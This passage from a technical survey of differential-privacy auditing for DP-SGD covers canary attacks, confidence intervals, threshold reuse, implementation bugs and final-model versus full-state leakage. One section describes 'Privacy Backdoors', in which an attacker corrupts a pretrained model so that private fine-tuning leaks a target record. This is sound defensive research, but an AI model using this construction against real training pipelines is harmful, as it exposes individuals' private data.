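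Cebere and colleagues also plotted the measured error rates against the fitted Gaussian curve for two of their audits, a small network after 1,250 steps and an artificial loss function after 25 steps, and found the difference negligible. This rules out a gross failure like the one-bit mechanism, but it is much weaker evidence about the part of the curve that determines ε at δ = 0.00001. With 2,500 models in each world, the auditor cannot observe error rates below 0.04%, whereas the false positive rate that determines ε at μ = 1 is about five in ten million.

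Two trade-off curves can agree at every error rate an audit can measure and still have quite different values of ε. For example, a valid trade-off curve can match the Gaussian curve with μ = 1 exactly as long as both error rates are above 0.04%, then run in a straight line to each end. Its ε at δ = 0.00001 is about 3.1, compared with 4.38 for the Gaussian. An audit of 5,000 models would have practically no chance of distinguishing the two.

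In some hidden-state audits, it is reasonable to assume that the trade-off curve is Gaussian. If the canary pushes one weight by the same amount at every step, and the other records hardly move that weight, then its final value is a sum of independent Gaussian noises, plus a fixed shift if the canary was included. The curve for that weight is very nearly Gaussian whether or not the adversary sees the intermediate steps. The assumption becomes doubtful when the canary's effect passes through later gradients, as with an input canary or a canary gradient inserted at only some steps.

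### Choosing the threshold on the same models

Before computing the bound, the formal procedure discards the models used to choose the threshold. Most published audits instead use the same scores to choose the threshold that gives the highest bound and to compute that bound. Modi and colleagues find this in the audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, and in those by Maddock, Zanella-Béguelin, Nasr, Cebere and their respective colleagues.

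A 95% confidence interval is valid only for a threshold fixed in advance. An auditor who tries hundreds of thresholds and reports the best will tend to pick one where chance favoured the attack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* makes the same criticism of many audits, which trace a whole curve of error rates and then attach a confidence interval valid only for a single point. It lists six further audits that report no interval.

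Instead of training fresh models, an auditor can divide the permitted failure probability by the number of thresholds tried (the Bonferroni correction). With 200 thresholds and 1,000 models per world, this lowers the highest certifiable ε from 5.6 to about 4.7. The loss is worse for imperfect attacks, and Modi and colleagues report that the correction often leaves almost nothing of the bound. They also considered joining the measured points with straight lines, which is valid because trade-off curves are convex. This doesn't raise the bound, because the logarithmic bound along any straight segment is highest at one of its ends, and those are measured points.

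Their measurements show how much the choice of method matters. They audited a small network trained on MNIST at a proven ε of 10, with a blank image as the canary and only the final model visible. The ranges below cover three splits of the models, with 25%, 50% or 75% set aside for choosing the threshold.

| Method | 400 models in total | 1,000 models in total |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit, threshold from the same models | 3.71 | 4.01 |
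| Gaussian fit, threshold from separate models | 0.77 to 2.71 | 1.86 to 2.87 |
| Logarithmic inequality, threshold from the same models | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Logarithmic inequality, threshold from separate models | 0.07 to 0.67 | 0.13 to 1.16 |

All these numbers come from the same network, attack and training procedure, but only the last row is a strict lower bound. Across their experiments, Modi and colleagues find that separating the models often makes the estimates 3 to 10 times looser. For a similar network on CIFAR-10, also at a proven ε of 10, every strict bound was zero, while reusing the models gave an estimate of 0.57.

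Only part of the drop comes from correcting inflated results. Setting models aside also leaves fewer for counting errors, which widens the intervals even if the original threshold was a fair choice. The results also vary a good deal between splits, as expected with so few models. The inflation is probably smaller than the factor of 3 to 10, but the two effects cannot be separated using the table.

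Nasr and colleagues call a bound with a reused threshold "technically not valid" and say that the practice has become common. They defend it by arguing that, with enough observations, every threshold gives the same μ for a truly Gaussian curve, so the auditor gains little by searching. In an example with 5,000 observations, the Gaussian bound hardly changed as they moved the threshold, while the logarithmic bound varied greatly.

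That defence works for an audit of single steps with full-state access, where the scores are Gaussian. It applies to a final model only if the curve is Gaussian there too. An auditor who reuses the threshold and fits a Gaussian to a final model therefore relies on the same assumption both to convert the results to ε and to justify reusing the models, and if the assumption is false, neither step is justified.

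Cebere and colleagues give a different reason. They accept that an adversary should choose the threshold on separate scores, but say they reused the scores to save computation. They argue that this is harmless because differential privacy holds against any classifier. That is true of a classifier's real error rates, but the auditor has only estimates, and choosing the classifier that looks best on a sample biases the estimates from that sample. With 5,000 models and one threshold to choose, the bias is probably small, except at strict thresholds, where the count depends on a few models.

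Modi and colleagues use both shortcuts for their main results. They are testing a defence that drops outlying records during training and want to show that little leakage remains, so a method that inflates leakage makes their defence look worse. They choose training settings on separate models that they then discard, and they publish the strict results alongside. Inflated leakage would instead support an auditor's claim that a bound is tight, and the nearly tight results for final models by Annamalai and De Cristofaro and by Cebere and colleagues depend on both shortcuts. When the canary enters at every step, there is independent reason to trust the Gaussian curve. The other nearly tight results are estimates that assume a Gaussian curve, and their stated 95% confidence does not cover the risk that the curve has another shape.

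## Auditing when every intermediate model is visible

An auditor with full-state access rarely has to guess the shape of the trade-off curve. Each score comes from one training step, where the noise is Gaussian by design, and a single run supplies thousands of scores. Nasr and colleagues based their 2023 audit on both facts.

### Scoring one step

The attack uses a gradient canary g of length C. At each step the auditor does the following.

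1. In the world with the canary, add g to the batch's clipped gradients. In the other world, leave it out.
2. Let the trainer add noise and update the model.
3. Subtract the new model from the old one and multiply by qn/η, which recovers the noisy gradient sum Gₜ.
4. Project the sum on the canary by computing xₜ = ⟨Gₜ, g⟩ / C².
5. Guess "in" if xₜ passes a threshold.

An auditor who runs the training code can read Gₜ directly and skip the subtraction.

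The canary adds exactly 1 to xₜ, and the training step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the other records add nothing, xₜ has mean 0 without the canary and mean 1 with it. The step therefore has μ = 1/σ, as in the privacy proof without sampling.

The other records add almost nothing if the auditor chooses g well. Nasr and colleagues use a Dirac canary, a gradient that equals C at one weight and zero everywhere else. Suppose the network has a million weights and an ordinary record spreads a gradient of length C evenly over them. That record puts C/1,000 on the canary's weight, and 4,096 such records with random signs add up to about 0.06C, while the noise on that weight is usually larger than C.

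*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of canaries left out of a real training run with simulated scores made of pure noise. The two sets of scores matched except in the extreme tails, where there were few samples. Canaries that spread their length over all the weights did slightly worse than the Dirac canary in Nasr and colleagues' tests, and moving the Dirac canary to a new weight at every step made little difference.

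### The best score for a whole run

In real training the canary enters each step only with probability q, and the adversary doesn't know which steps. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) derives the best test for an adversary who sees every model.

Without the canary, xₜ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². With it, xₜ comes from that same Gaussian with probability 1 − q, and from one with mean 1 with probability q. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities at x is

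exp( −(x − 1)²/(2σ²) + x²/(2σ²) ) = exp( (2x − 1)/(2σ²) ),

so the likelihood ratio for one step is 1 − q + q·exp((2x − 1)/(2σ²)). Each step has fresh noise and a fresh draw of the batch, so the ratios multiply across steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

S = Σₜ log( 1 − q + q·exp( (2xₜ − 1)/(2σ²) ) ).

The adversary guesses "in" when S exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test has a lower false negative rate at the same false positive rate.

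When q is small, the formula gives high projections much more weight than low ones. At σ = 1 and q = 1%, a projection of 6 adds 1.23 to S and a projection of 3 adds 0.11. A negative projection, however extreme, subtracts at most about 0.01. The canary is absent from 99% of steps even when it is in the dataset, so a low value gives almost no evidence about whether it was included.

If the canary enters every step, q = 1 and each term becomes (2xₜ − 1)/(2σ²). S then depends only on the sum of the projections, which an adversary could also get from the first and last models.

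With sampling, the total loses some information, though sometimes very little. Agrawal and colleagues score canaries by the total. In their run at a proven ε of 8 (2,500 steps, a sampling rate of 8.2% and σ = 2.62), measuring the two distributions of that total perfectly would give an ε of about 7.5.

### What the intermediate models add

Full-state access helps the auditor in two ways that have little to do with each other.

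An adversary who sees every intermediate model can examine the evidence from each step before later steps add more noise. Suppose σ is 0.5, training has 1,024 steps, and the canary enters 10 of them. In each of those 10 steps, the canary adds C to a sum whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5C, so a single step can give strong evidence. An adversary who sees only the total over the whole run has to detect the canary's combined contribution of 10C in noise with a standard deviation of 16C.

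The other is statistical. Each step draws new noise and so counts as a fresh trial of the guessing game, which is why Nasr and colleagues needed only two training runs for each audit. (Agrawal and colleagues write that the method takes thousands of runs, which is true only of the attack on the final model.)

The published pseudocode implements the two runs as a single run that computes two noisy sums at each step. Only the sum without the canary updates the model, so the canary never affects training. This is harmless with full-state access because the adversary knows the current model at every step and only needs to judge the next update.

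The score S sums over a whole run, so a run with one canary gives only one value of S. Estimating the error rates of a test based on S therefore takes many runs. Scoring the steps separately gives thousands of trials, but each trial tests only one step.

### From one step to the whole run

Nasr and colleagues therefore measure the leakage of a single step and use it to calculate the leakage of the run. They set the canary's sampling rate to 1, so that it enters every step when it is in the dataset, while ordinary records keep the rate q. They use the error rates to get a lower bound on the step's μ. They then treat 1/μ as the code's apparent noise multiplier and enter it into a privacy accountant with the real q and T.

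In Agrawal and colleagues' run, the true μ of a step is 1/2.62, or 0.38. An attack that puts its threshold halfway between the two means errs about 42% of the time in each world. With 2,500 scores per world, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on each error rate is about 44%, which lowers the estimate of μ to 0.28. Composed over the run, that gives an ε of roughly 5.3 instead of 8. Nasr and colleagues' Clopper-Pearson figure for a run of the same length and batch size is 5.80, so sampling error alone can account for a gap of that size.

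Lower bounds for single steps don't combine in general, because the record that leaks most at one step may leak little at the next. They combine here because the same canary can have length C at every step and Gaussian steps compose exactly.

The calculation also assumes that the code samples batches at the rate q and stops after T steps, neither of which the audit measures. Nasr and colleagues did test a sampled canary separately, with a sampling rate of one quarter and 10,000 observations. The attack's error rates were above the theoretical curve, particularly at high false positive rates. Annamalai later explained that a similar mismatch arose because the calculated curve covers both adding and removing a record, while an attack in one direction can match only part of it.

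The third assumption is that the adversary sees every intermediate model. Composition adds up the privacy losses of all T steps, so the total applies to an adversary who sees all T projections. It is therefore not a lower bound on the privacy loss from releasing only the final model.

### Results on ordinary datasets

In *Adversary Instantiation*, the audit was tight only when the auditor chose all the other records. Nasr and colleagues repeated the test with unmodified data. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with batches of 4,096 images, and it reached about 79% accuracy at a proven ε of 8. A smaller convolutional network trained for 20,000 steps with batches of 256 and reached about 60%. They also trained a three-layer network on the Purchase shopping records, and a Wide ResNet on images of random pixels with random labels.

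The table gives the lower bounds from the Bayesian intervals, with the more conservative Clopper-Pearson bounds in brackets.

| Proven ε | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, smaller network | Purchase | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 (0.75) | 0.94 (0.77) | 0.89 (0.78) | 0.90 (0.74) |
| 4 | 3.73 (3.40) | 3.80 (3.34) | 3.60 (3.54) | 3.52 (3.14) |
| 8 | 7.09 (5.80) | 7.12 (6.12) | 6.94 (6.40) | 7.12 (7.14) |
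| 16 | 13.95 (11.14) | 13.80 (12.08) | 13.80 (12.42) | 15.14 (13.14) |

The columns are nearly the same. Lu and colleagues suggested in 2022 that leakage depends on the dataset. Nasr and colleagues take their own results as evidence against this and attribute the earlier finding to weak attacks. They are right for this adversary, but the agreement is unsurprising because the attack's score consists of the canary, the noise and a negligible contribution from everyone else's data. The experiment mainly shows that an adversary who can plant a gradient and see every step doesn't need to control the rest of the dataset.

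### Comparison with attacks on the final model

When Nasr and colleagues could query only the final CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, their best lower bound was the 1.6 already mentioned. They got much lower bounds with their other networks and datasets.

The final model's loss can reveal a planted image, or canary, when training adds no noise. Another experiment clipped gradients without adding noise, and trained 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without. The loss alone gave lower bounds of 23.4, 26.8 and 41.0 at clipping norms of 0.1, 1 and 10, while an attack without errors would have given 44. The noise therefore defeats this attack, though a better attack on the same noisy model might still detect the canary.

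An adversary between these two extremes, who sees every model but can plant only inputs, helps separate the causes. At each step the auditor crafts an image whose gradient is nearly orthogonal to the average gradient of similar images, so that it stands out in the sum. The audit was almost tight on Wide ResNets for proven values of ε below 10, but left a large gap on the smaller network. Losing the ability to plant gradients therefore seems to weaken the adversary much less than losing the intermediate models, at least on the network where the final-model attack did best.

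Two features of the experiment make that comparison too favourable to input canaries. First, the auditor could craft a new image for each step, whereas a person's record stays the same throughout training. Second, Nasr and colleagues estimated the leakage per step from only the first 250 steps, because on CIFAR-10 those steps leaked more than later ones. If they composed that figure over all 2,500 steps, as in their other audits, the result overstates what the whole run leaks through such images. They don't explain why the leakage fell, and it did not fall on the random images.

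### Finding faults in the code

Even if an algorithm's privacy proof is correct, its implementation can have bugs. Full-state access is well suited to finding them because a tight audit can detect privacy loss slightly above the claimed ε, and a test that needs two training runs can be part of routine development.

Assuming a Gaussian curve is also mostly safe when the audit is meant to find faults. If the code is correct, each step has a Gaussian curve with μ = 1/σ, so error rates below that curve show that the code is faulty, whatever the shape of its actual curve. The size of the reported ε is less reliable, because a faulty step need not be Gaussian.

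Nasr and colleagues planted three faults in code with a claimed ε of 1.27 and audited single steps.

The code averaged the gradients before clipping, so one record with an enormous gradient can determine the direction of the whole average. Every statistical method tested gave a lower bound above 1.27. The Gaussian method gave more than 35, while the methods that did not assume the Gaussian curve stayed below 10, which might suggest that some protection was left.

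**Repeated noise.** The random number generator could start from only 100 seeds, so there were only 100 possible noise vectors. An adversary who knew the generator could try them all. An official example for JAX, a widely used machine-learning library, once had a similar bug, reusing a seed for different sets of parameters. The Gaussian method and the Katz-log interval detected the fault, but the logarithmic inequality with Clopper-Pearson or Bayesian intervals did not.

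A training run can add slightly too little noise when several machines each add noise to their own share of a batch and the programmer gets the scale wrong. The Gaussian method detected this fault once the true ε reached about 1.6. The other methods still missed it at 2.17.

*Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) shortened the test further by letting the auditor stop mid-run. The auditor keeps a running product that starts at 1 and changes with each new pair of scores. If the code is as private as claimed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can check it after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 20. On a non-private implementation of DP-SGD, the test rejected a claimed ε of 0.01 per step after 60 observations on average, and a claim of 0.1 after 75.

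The test is much less useful for larger values of ε because it measures a distance between the two sets of scores, and that distance approaches its maximum as ε grows. An ε of 3 and a much larger ε therefore produce almost the same distance. Even after 2,500 observations, the lower bound for the non-private implementation was only 0.59.

### A fault found from the final model

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) found a real fault with far less access. It audited Backpropagation Clipping, a training method by Timothy Stevens and colleagues that clips the signals passing through each layer of a network instead of each record's finished gradient. The method's public code trained a model to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

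The auditors treated the code as a black box and used only the finished model's loss on one planted image. They took images from the MNIST test set, gave them wrong labels and added a small checkerboard pattern in the corner. They tried 25 images, with 1,000 models for each, and kept the image that gave the highest lower bound. They used another 2,000 models to choose a threshold for the loss, and threw away the models from both stages.

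They then trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. The loss fell below the threshold in 4,922 of the models trained with the image and in 174 of the others. Applying Clopper-Pearson limits and the logarithmic inequality to these counts gives ε > 2.79 with more than 99.99999% confidence. The bound does not depend on an assumed curve or on reused models.

The noise was too small by a factor of 4,096 because of a mistake about batch size. The code averaged the losses over the batch before clipping, so each record's signal had already been divided by the batch size when it was clipped. The programmers then divided by the batch size again when they calculated how much one record could change the result. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and increased the noise, which significantly lowered the model's accuracy.

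A check that needs much less compute would have caught the error. If one record can change the batch's gradient by at most the code's stated bound s, then a batch of B records can't produce a gradient longer than B·s. Tramèr and colleagues found that gradients in the original code exceeded this limit.

The measured ε of 2.79 greatly understates the privacy loss. The claimed ε of 0.21 corresponds to a μ of about 0.06, and noise that is 4,096 times too small raises μ to roughly 250, for which the proof would give an ε of more than 10,000. The measured value was still high enough to refute the claim. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about 8 hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute it with 99% confidence.

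### Which faults need full-state access

An audit can detect a fault only if the faulty code leaks so much that the audit's estimate, which is usually too low, still exceeds the claimed ε. The table lists the faults above and three that Agrawal and colleagues planted. They summed the scores of thousands of canaries over one run with full-state access.

| Fault | Audit | Claimed ε | True ε | Measured lower bound | Access used |
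|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise too small by the batch size | Tramèr and colleagues | 0.21 | Over 10,000 | 2.79 | Final model's loss |
| Clipping after averaging | Nasr and colleagues | 1.27 | Very large | Over 35 | All models |
| Only 100 noise vectors | Nasr and colleagues | 1.27 | Very large | Over 1.27 | All models |
| Slightly too little noise | Nasr and colleagues | 1.27 | About 1.6 | Over 1.27 | All models |
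| Noise set for half the real clipping norm | Agrawal and colleagues | 8 | 21.98 | 15.84 | All models |
| Twice the stated number of steps | Agrawal and colleagues | 8 | 12.12 | 9.78 | All models |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | Agrawal and colleagues | 8 | 18.88 | 16.16 | All models |

Query access was enough to detect the fault in Backpropagation Clipping. The experiment with clipping alone shows that query access would also detect code that omits the noise. It would probably detect clipping after averaging too, since that fault leaks so much, although nobody seems to have tested this.

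The final-model attack can't detect the small noise error. On CIFAR-10 it recovered at most about a fifth of the proven ε, so a fault would have to raise the true ε to more than five times the claimed value before the attack could detect it. None of Agrawal and colleagues' three faults raises ε that much. An auditor who also chooses the initial weights, as Annamalai and De Cristofaro did, might do better on the largest of them. It is an open question whether the repeated noise would be detectable from a final model.

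An audit that scores single steps can miss bugs even when the auditor sees every intermediate model. Nasr and colleagues warn that their audit would probably miss a fault in how the code samples batches. It would also miss extra training steps, because it takes both the sampling rate and the number of steps from the accountant instead of measuring them. Agrawal and colleagues' audit catches these faults because it measures the whole run. Planting a gradient also bypasses the code that computes and clips the gradients of real records, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide* does not count such audits as end-to-end and warns that they may miss a large class of bugs. An attack on the final model is weak, but it tests the training code exactly as users run it.

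*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* takes an intermediate approach with a "privacy debugger" for developers whose software chains many private components and is hard to test from its inputs and outputs alone.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that an audit that finds no violation doesn't confirm that the code is private. The guarantee covers every possible record, so the code could still have violated it even if their chosen image had failed to expose the fault. Their argument is better than that of *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, which suggests that a failed attempt to refute the guarantee assures programmers, at some level of confidence, that the code satisfies it. With their attack, a true ε in the thousands looked like 2.79, so the same code would have passed if the claimed ε had been 3.

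## Auditing the final model when the planted record is used at every step

An adversary who sees only the final model can't compose the leakage of individual steps, but can still do as well as one who sees every model if the canary enters every step and always pushes the same weight in the same direction. The final value of that weight then contains all the evidence that the intermediate models would have provided.

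### Why the last model is enough

Let the gradient canary equal C in one coordinate and zero everywhere else. Take the total change in that weight over the run, θ₀ − θ_T, and multiply it by qn/η to undo the step size. Call the result Δ. Each training step adds to Δ the batch's clipped gradients in that coordinate, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. Suppose for now that the other records contribute nothing there. After T steps,

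Δ ~ N(0, Tσ²C²) without the canary, and

Δ ~ N(TC, Tσ²C²) with it.

The two means differ by TC and the standard deviation is √T·σC, so μ = TC / (√T·σC) = √T/σ. Composition gives the same μ for an adversary who sees every model.

With T = 250 and σ = 15.8, a single step has μ of about 0.06, so it provides almost no evidence. Over the whole run, the canary shifts Δ by 250C, and the noise in Δ has a standard deviation of √250 × 15.8C, also about 250C. So for the whole run μ is 1 and ε is about 4.38 at δ = 0.00001, whether the adversary holds all 250 models or only the last.

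When the canary is in every step, an adversary who knows only θ₀ and θ_T can test for it as well as one who sees every intermediate state. The score of the best full-state test, S = (2Δ/C − T)/(2σ²), depends on the steps only through their total, Δ, which makes Δ a sufficient statistic. Once Δ is fixed, the way it divides among the steps depends only on the noise and follows the same distribution with or without the canary. The adversary could therefore generate a random path from θ₀ to θ_T that is exactly as informative about the canary as the real one.

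The two values of ε are therefore equal, and no proof could give the final model a smaller one in this case.

The equality holds only with a constant learning rate. If the rate changes, Δ becomes a weighted sum of the steps, with different weights from those the best test would use. With a learning rate that falls steadily to zero, the same canary gives μ of about 0.87 instead of 1, and ε of about 3.7 instead of 4.38. An adversary with all the models could undo the weighting and recover the full 4.38. Cebere and colleagues keep the rate fixed and train without momentum, so their experiments match the simple derivation.

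### Two ways to choose the weight

Their first attack picks a weight at random. The canary has magnitude C in that weight at every step, and the attack's score is how far the weight has moved from its initial value.

The other attack rehearses the training to find a quiet weight. The auditor simulates the run four times, ranks the weights by how much they moved, and plants the canary in the one that moved least. Cebere and colleagues tried simulations with and without the training noise, and ranked the weights either by their accumulated movement over the steps or by their distance from the start at the end. Simulating without noise and accumulating the movement worked best. That makes sense, since noise moves all the weights by similar amounts and hides the differences between them, while a weight that swings back and forth can end up near its starting point. (Anyone who reimplements the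 attack should add up absolute changes, as *Beyond Membership* does. The pseudocode in Cebere and colleagues' appendix adds signed changes, which cancel and leave only the distance from start to finish.)

In both attacks, the auditor fixes the whole sequence of gradients before training starts, whereas the gradient attack in *Adversary Instantiation* needed intermediate models even to build the canary.

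### What the auditor still has to know

For the random-weight attack, the auditor only has to know the clipping norm, insert the canary at every step and read one weight at the end. The attack doesn't use the training data, the make-up of the batches or the noise multiplier. It doesn't need the learning rate either, because rescaling every score by the same factor doesn't change the comparison between runs. The rehearsed attack replays the training, so it requires the architecture, the loss, the data, the batches and the learning rate.

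Both attacks also subtract the initial weight, so the finding that knowing θ₀ mattered little is hard to reconcile with Cebere and colleagues' settings. At a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 128 and C = 1, the canary moves its weight by about 0.02 over 250 steps, and the noise gives the final value a standard deviation of about 0.005. Xavier initialisation, which they used, gives the weights in a layer with 400 inputs and 120 outputs a standard deviation of about 0.06. If every run drew a new starting value that the adversary couldn't see, this extra spread would cut μ from about 4 to about 0.3. The chosen weight may always have started at the same value, as bias terms often do, or the test may have used other settings. An auditor should assume the attack needs θ₀, or plant the canary in a weight with a fixed starting value.

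The adversary has no use for the list of batches, but the upper bound must still be calculated as if the canary were in all of them, so the matching ε includes no benefit from random sampling. This setting applies to a trainer who uses the full dataset at every step, or to a device that takes part in every round of federated learning, but not to a record that an ordinary DP-SGD run samples now and then.

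### Results on three networks

Cebere and colleagues audited two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network (ConvNet) with 62,006 weights and a ResNet with about 11.2 million. For each experiment, they trained 5,000 models for 250 steps, including the canary at every step in about half of them. They repeated the audits at clipping norms of 1, 2 and 4. The random-weight attack matched the upper bound on both networks, and rehearsing the training did not improve the result.

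With the audited run's noise multiplier of 4, the formula above gives μ of about 3.95 at the end of training, or an ε of about 24. That is far more leakage than a trainer would want to promise, and far more than an audit with 5,000 models can certify without an assumption about the curve. With 2,500 models in each world, the logarithmic inequality gives a lower bound on ε of at most about 6.5, even for an attack that makes no errors. The claim of tightness therefore depends on the Gaussian fit, which is sound here as long as the other records don't affect the weight. Even with this fit, an ideal attack with its threshold midway between the two means would typically report an ε of about 22 because of sampling error.

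The same attack was also tight on AlexNet, an older image classifier, when Cebere and colleagues started from a version pre-trained on public images and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. *Beyond Membership* adapted the rehearsed attack to datasets that differ by one replaced record. One world gets +C in the quiet weight and the other gets −C, which doubles the distance between the means. The estimates closely followed the upper bound for replacement, both for a fine-tuned image model and for a network trained from scratch on shopping records. The second network used DP-Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients, so Δ is no longer a plain sum. The attack evidently still works when training departs somewhat from the derivation.

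Cebere and colleagues' third network was much harder to audit. It has 68 weights, and they trained it on Housing, a table of house prices, with batches of 400. Over five repetitions, the random-weight attack fell short of the upper bound, while the rehearsed attack came close to it and varied little.

They also tried a canary that points in a random direction across all the weights, as Andrew and colleagues had done, and scored it by the angle between the canary and the model's total change. In a large network, a random direction is almost at right angles to any change caused by the real data, because the cosine of the angle has a standard deviation of 1/√p for p weights. With 68 weights, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so overlaps are common. On Housing, this canary did worse than the single-weight canaries.

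### Comparison with the loss-based attack

The baseline in these experiments was the usual attack on the final model, which checks the model's loss on a mislabelled record. This attack was loose on the CIFAR-10 networks, very loose in some settings, and weaker than all the gradient canaries on Housing.

Much of the loss in power occurs because the record's gradient is shorter than the clipping norm C, as it is early in training on the small ConvNet. The gradient is longer on the ResNet. Raising C reduces power further, because the noise grows with C while a gradient already shorter than C does not. In the worked example, if the gradient always points in the same known direction but averages half the clipping norm, μ falls from 1 to 0.5 and ε from 4.38 to about 2.0. These figures exclude any power lost by using the loss as a score. The auditor could tune C to suit the record, but would have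 to see the gradients during training.

### Why the number of weights matters

The derivation assumed that the other records contribute nothing to the canary's weight. In a large network this is nearly true of any weight. Cebere and colleagues estimate the batch's contribution to one weight as roughly C·B/p, where B is the batch size and p is the number of weights. This estimate is too low. If gradients are spread evenly over the weights, the batch contributes about C·√(B/p) to each weight when the signs are random, and C·B/√p when they all agree.

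| Network | Weights | Batch size | Batch's push, random signs | Batch's push, all aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 11,173,962 | 128 | 0.003C | 0.04C |
| ConvNet | 62,006 | 128 | 0.05C | 0.5C |
| Housing network | 68 | 400 | 2.4C | 49C |

At each step, the canary pushes the weight by C and the noise is 4C. On the ResNet, the real data's effect on that weight is negligible even in the worst case, when every record pushes it in the same direction. The ConvNet has less margin, though records rarely push a single weight so consistently in one direction. On the Housing network, the real data pushes the weight harder than the canary does, even when the records push in random directions.

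A strong push from the data would not hurt the attack if it were the same in every run, because it would move the scores in both worlds equally and the auditor would only have to shift the threshold. But real gradients depend on the weight's value. When the canary displaces a weight that matters to the model, the other records' gradients tend to push it back. If they undo 10% of the displacement at each step, the canary's shift in the worked example levels off at ten times a single push instead of growing to 250 times, and μ falls from 1 to 0.28. If they undo only 1%, μ is still 0.82. A weight that hardly moves in rehearsal is probably one that the other records' gradients do little to correct, which would explain why the rehearsed attack does so much better on Housing.

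So when the real gradients do respond, the final model can reveal less than the full sequence of models. Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy to a record used at every step, but their conclusion is about the worst case that the guarantee has to cover, not about every network.

### Could a real record produce these gradients?

One objection is that no real record behaves like this canary. A real record's gradient would have to be nonzero in only one weight, keep its full length for the whole run, and never change as the model learns. In an ordinary network, a record's gradient is nonzero in many weights, and it usually shrinks as the model fits the record.

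Cebere and colleagues answer that the privacy proof covers any sequence of clipped gradients, so an audit of the proof may use any such sequence. They add that, because neural networks are so irregular, some record could probably produce any given sequence. Their argument about the proof is right. For example, if the loss on each record is linear in the weights, every record has a constant gradient, and one record's gradient can be C in a single weight while the other records' gradients are zero. DP-SGD's proof covers that loss too, and the derivation above is then exact. Their claim about neural networks is a conjecture, because nothing guarantees that such a record exists for a particular network and loss.

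*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how an attacker can create one by corrupting the pretrained model that a victim then fine-tunes with DP-SGD. In the simplest version, the victim trains only the last layer. The attacker sets the frozen layers so that one unit gives a very large output on a target record and zero on every other record. The gradient of a last-layer weight is proportional to the output of the unit that feeds it, so the target record can produce a large gradient in the weights fed by this unit, while every other record produces none there.

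1. The other records never touch the weights attached to this unit.
2. The target's gradient is so large there that, after clipping, almost all of its length sits on those weights.

The large output also makes the model confidently misclassify the target. The gradient then falls on two weights, one for the true class and one for the wrong class, with magnitude C/√2 on each and opposite signs. Subtracting one weight's change from the other's and dividing by √2 gives a score that moves by C whenever the target is in a batch. The attacker can get the same score without reading the weights, by querying the model on the target before and after fine-tuning. In a second version, the victim trains the last three layers, and the gradient concentrates on a single bias term.

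If the target enters every batch, this score has the distributions derived above. In Feng and Tramèr's experiments the target entered only 1% of the batches, so the score followed a mixture of Gaussians because the number of times the target was used varied from run to run. They fine-tuned a small network on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. With perfectly concentrated gradients, the attack would yield 64% of the proven ε at a proven ε of 1, and 72% or 73% at 3, 5 or 8. They call this close to tight, but the gap is larger than in the every-step audits. Some of it probably comes from the random sampling, and some from their accounting method, which tends to overstate ε.

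Feng and Tramèr calculated their figures for ε rather than training thousands of models and counting errors. They measured how much of the target's gradient landed on the intended weights, found it was at least 97%, and computed ε from the formula for the mixture. In the worked example, a concentration of 97% would lower ε only slightly, from 4.38 to about 4.2. But the formula also assumes that the gradient keeps landing on those weights throughout training. If the target's predicted class changed partway through, its gradient would move to other weights and the calculation would be wrong. An attacker who sets the last layer's initial values can prevent this by making one weight dominate. Where the victim sets them at random, Feng and Tramèr judged the risk to be small by a rough calculation and ignored it. They also kept the earlier layers frozen and did not test DP-SGD on a fully trainable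 network.

The construction answers only part of the objection. A trainer who fine-tunes weights from an untrusted source should not rely on hiding checkpoints for protection, but the attack gives no reason to think that such records exist in a network with ordinary weights. In *Beyond Membership*'s network trained from scratch, the gradient canaries followed the upper bound for replacement, while specially crafted records never exceeded the smaller upper bound for adding or removing a record. Real records may well leak less there. But as Feng and Tramèr point out, a proof of a smaller ε for the final model would have to assume something about the model that rules out their backdoor, and the standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes nothing about the weights.

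## Auditing the final model when the planted record is used at some steps

In an ordinary DP-SGD run, a record enters only some of the batches. At a sampling rate of 1%, the canary misses about 99 steps in every 100, and the trainer still adds noise at each of those steps to the weight that the canary pushes. The final value of that weight is then no longer as useful to an auditor as the full sequence of models, because it also includes the noise from the many steps that didn't use the canary.

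### What the final weight leaves out

An adversary who sees every model can score the gradient canary's projection at each step, while one who sees only the final model gets their sum.

Suppose σ is 1 and the sampling rate is 1%. Two steps have projections of 6 and 0 in one run, and 3 and 3 in another, so the sum is 6 in both. The best full-state score is 1.23 for the first run and 0.21 for the second, because noise alone is much less likely to produce a projection of 6 than two projections of 3. An adversary with only the final model sees just the sum, so they can't tell the two runs apart.

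The sum is as good as the full sequence only when the canary enters every step.

### An exact answer for linear losses

In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) calculated how much the final model leaks in the one case simple enough to solve, where every record's loss is a linear function of the weights and its gradient is therefore constant. Nobody would train such a model, since a linear loss has no minimum. They chose this case because existing audits find the most leakage when the planted record's gradient is constant and doesn't affect the other records' gradients.

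Their theorem covers random batches, secret batch membership and neighbours that differ by one added record. In units of C, the adversary has to tell apart

P = Binomial(T, q) + N(0, Tσ²), with the canary, and

Q = N(0, Tσ²), without it.

The binomial term is the number of batches that contained the canary. For any ε, the matching δ is the largest value that either P(S) − e^ε·Q(S) or Q(S) − e^ε·P(S) takes over all sets S. Solving for ε at a fixed δ gives the linear-loss estimate.

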